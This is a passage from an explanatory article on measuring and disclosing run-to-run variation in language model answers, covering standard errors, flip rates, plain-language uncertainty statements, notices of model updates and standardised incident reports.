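Publishing run-to-run variation also helps outsiders check the service. The network warns that companies sometimes serve a model in a degraded state, and advises evaluators to compare their own results with the developer's. Suppose the developer reports 70.0% from five runs, and an evaluator runs the same 500 questions once and gets 66.8%. Since the questions are the same, only the variation in answers matters, and the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points. A 3.2-point gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it deserves investigation. If the developer had published only the standard error for similar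 questions, the evaluator might have put the standard error of the gap at 2.7 points and dismissed the gap.

#### Averages are enough for ranking

An average score is enough if a buyer only wants to know which of two models gets more questions right and one leads by ten points on a large test. Leading models are often much closer than that, and repeated runs are one of the best ways to compare them more precisely.

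A buyer also can't use an average to choose between equally accurate models. The Princeton researchers point out that one model may fail on the same tasks every time, while another fails on different tasks each time. An organisation can identify the tasks that always fail and send them to a person, but it can't do this when the failures change from run to run. On factual questions, though, fixed failures include stable errors, so which model is safer depends on whether anyone will look for them.

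#### Ordinary users may misread the figures

The hardest objection to answer is that someone may take a flip rate of 7% to mean that the other 93% of answers are right, or take "stable" to mean "correct". Providers can reduce this risk by publishing the full table for technical readers and a short statement in whole numbers for everyone else. For the invented model, the statement could read: "Out of 100 questions like these, the model gets about 70 right. If you ask them all again, about 12 answers will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some wrong answers will stay the same however many times you ask."

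Providers should test such a statement on real users before relying on it, because people don't always take conflicting answers as a warning.

### Telling users about model changes

A disclosure goes out of date when the provider replaces the model. When OpenAI announced that it had put a new model behind "chat-latest", it told users to expect differences, but users can't work out from a name and a date how many answers changed. Before a switch, the provider could run the same questions on both versions and publish the changes in each direction.

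Suppose the new model mostly gets 34 questions right that the old one mostly got wrong, and mostly gets 22 wrong that the old one mostly got right. The new model's score rises by 12 questions, or 2.4 percentage points, but 56 answers have changed. To find out how many of these changes could be chance, the provider should also repeat the full set of runs on the old version. If 20 questions change between the old version's two sets of runs, the update probably accounts for most of the 56. A customer who depends on particular answers has good reason to test them before moving to the new version.

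Providers can give advance notice of planned updates but not of faults, which they may take weeks to discover. The Princeton researchers suggest learning from aviation, where a reporting system collects incident reports in a standard form. For a language model, each report could give the dates, the products affected, the share of requests involved and the effect on a fixed set of questions. Anthropic's public accounts of its 2025 and 2026 problems contain some of this information, but a company that chooses its own format can leave out inconvenient details.

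### Showing uncertainty beside an answer

Users are more likely to see a warning next to an answer than to read a table on a provider's website. A chat app could sample several answers in the background and add a note on how many agreed. Doing this for every question would multiply the running cost, so the app might do it only for questions about medicines, law or money, or for answers that a cheaper check has flagged.

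The note could do harm when the model repeats an error, because people in Lee and colleagues' study found unanimous passages persuasive even when the passages were wrong. If the provider shows agreement at all, it should also state how often such answers were right in tests. For the invented model, the note could read: "The model gave the same answer every time. In tests, about one in five such answers was wrong."

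That rate has to be measured on questions like the user's. If the provider has no suitable test results, the app can still warn users about conflicting answers and link to a source that settles the question.
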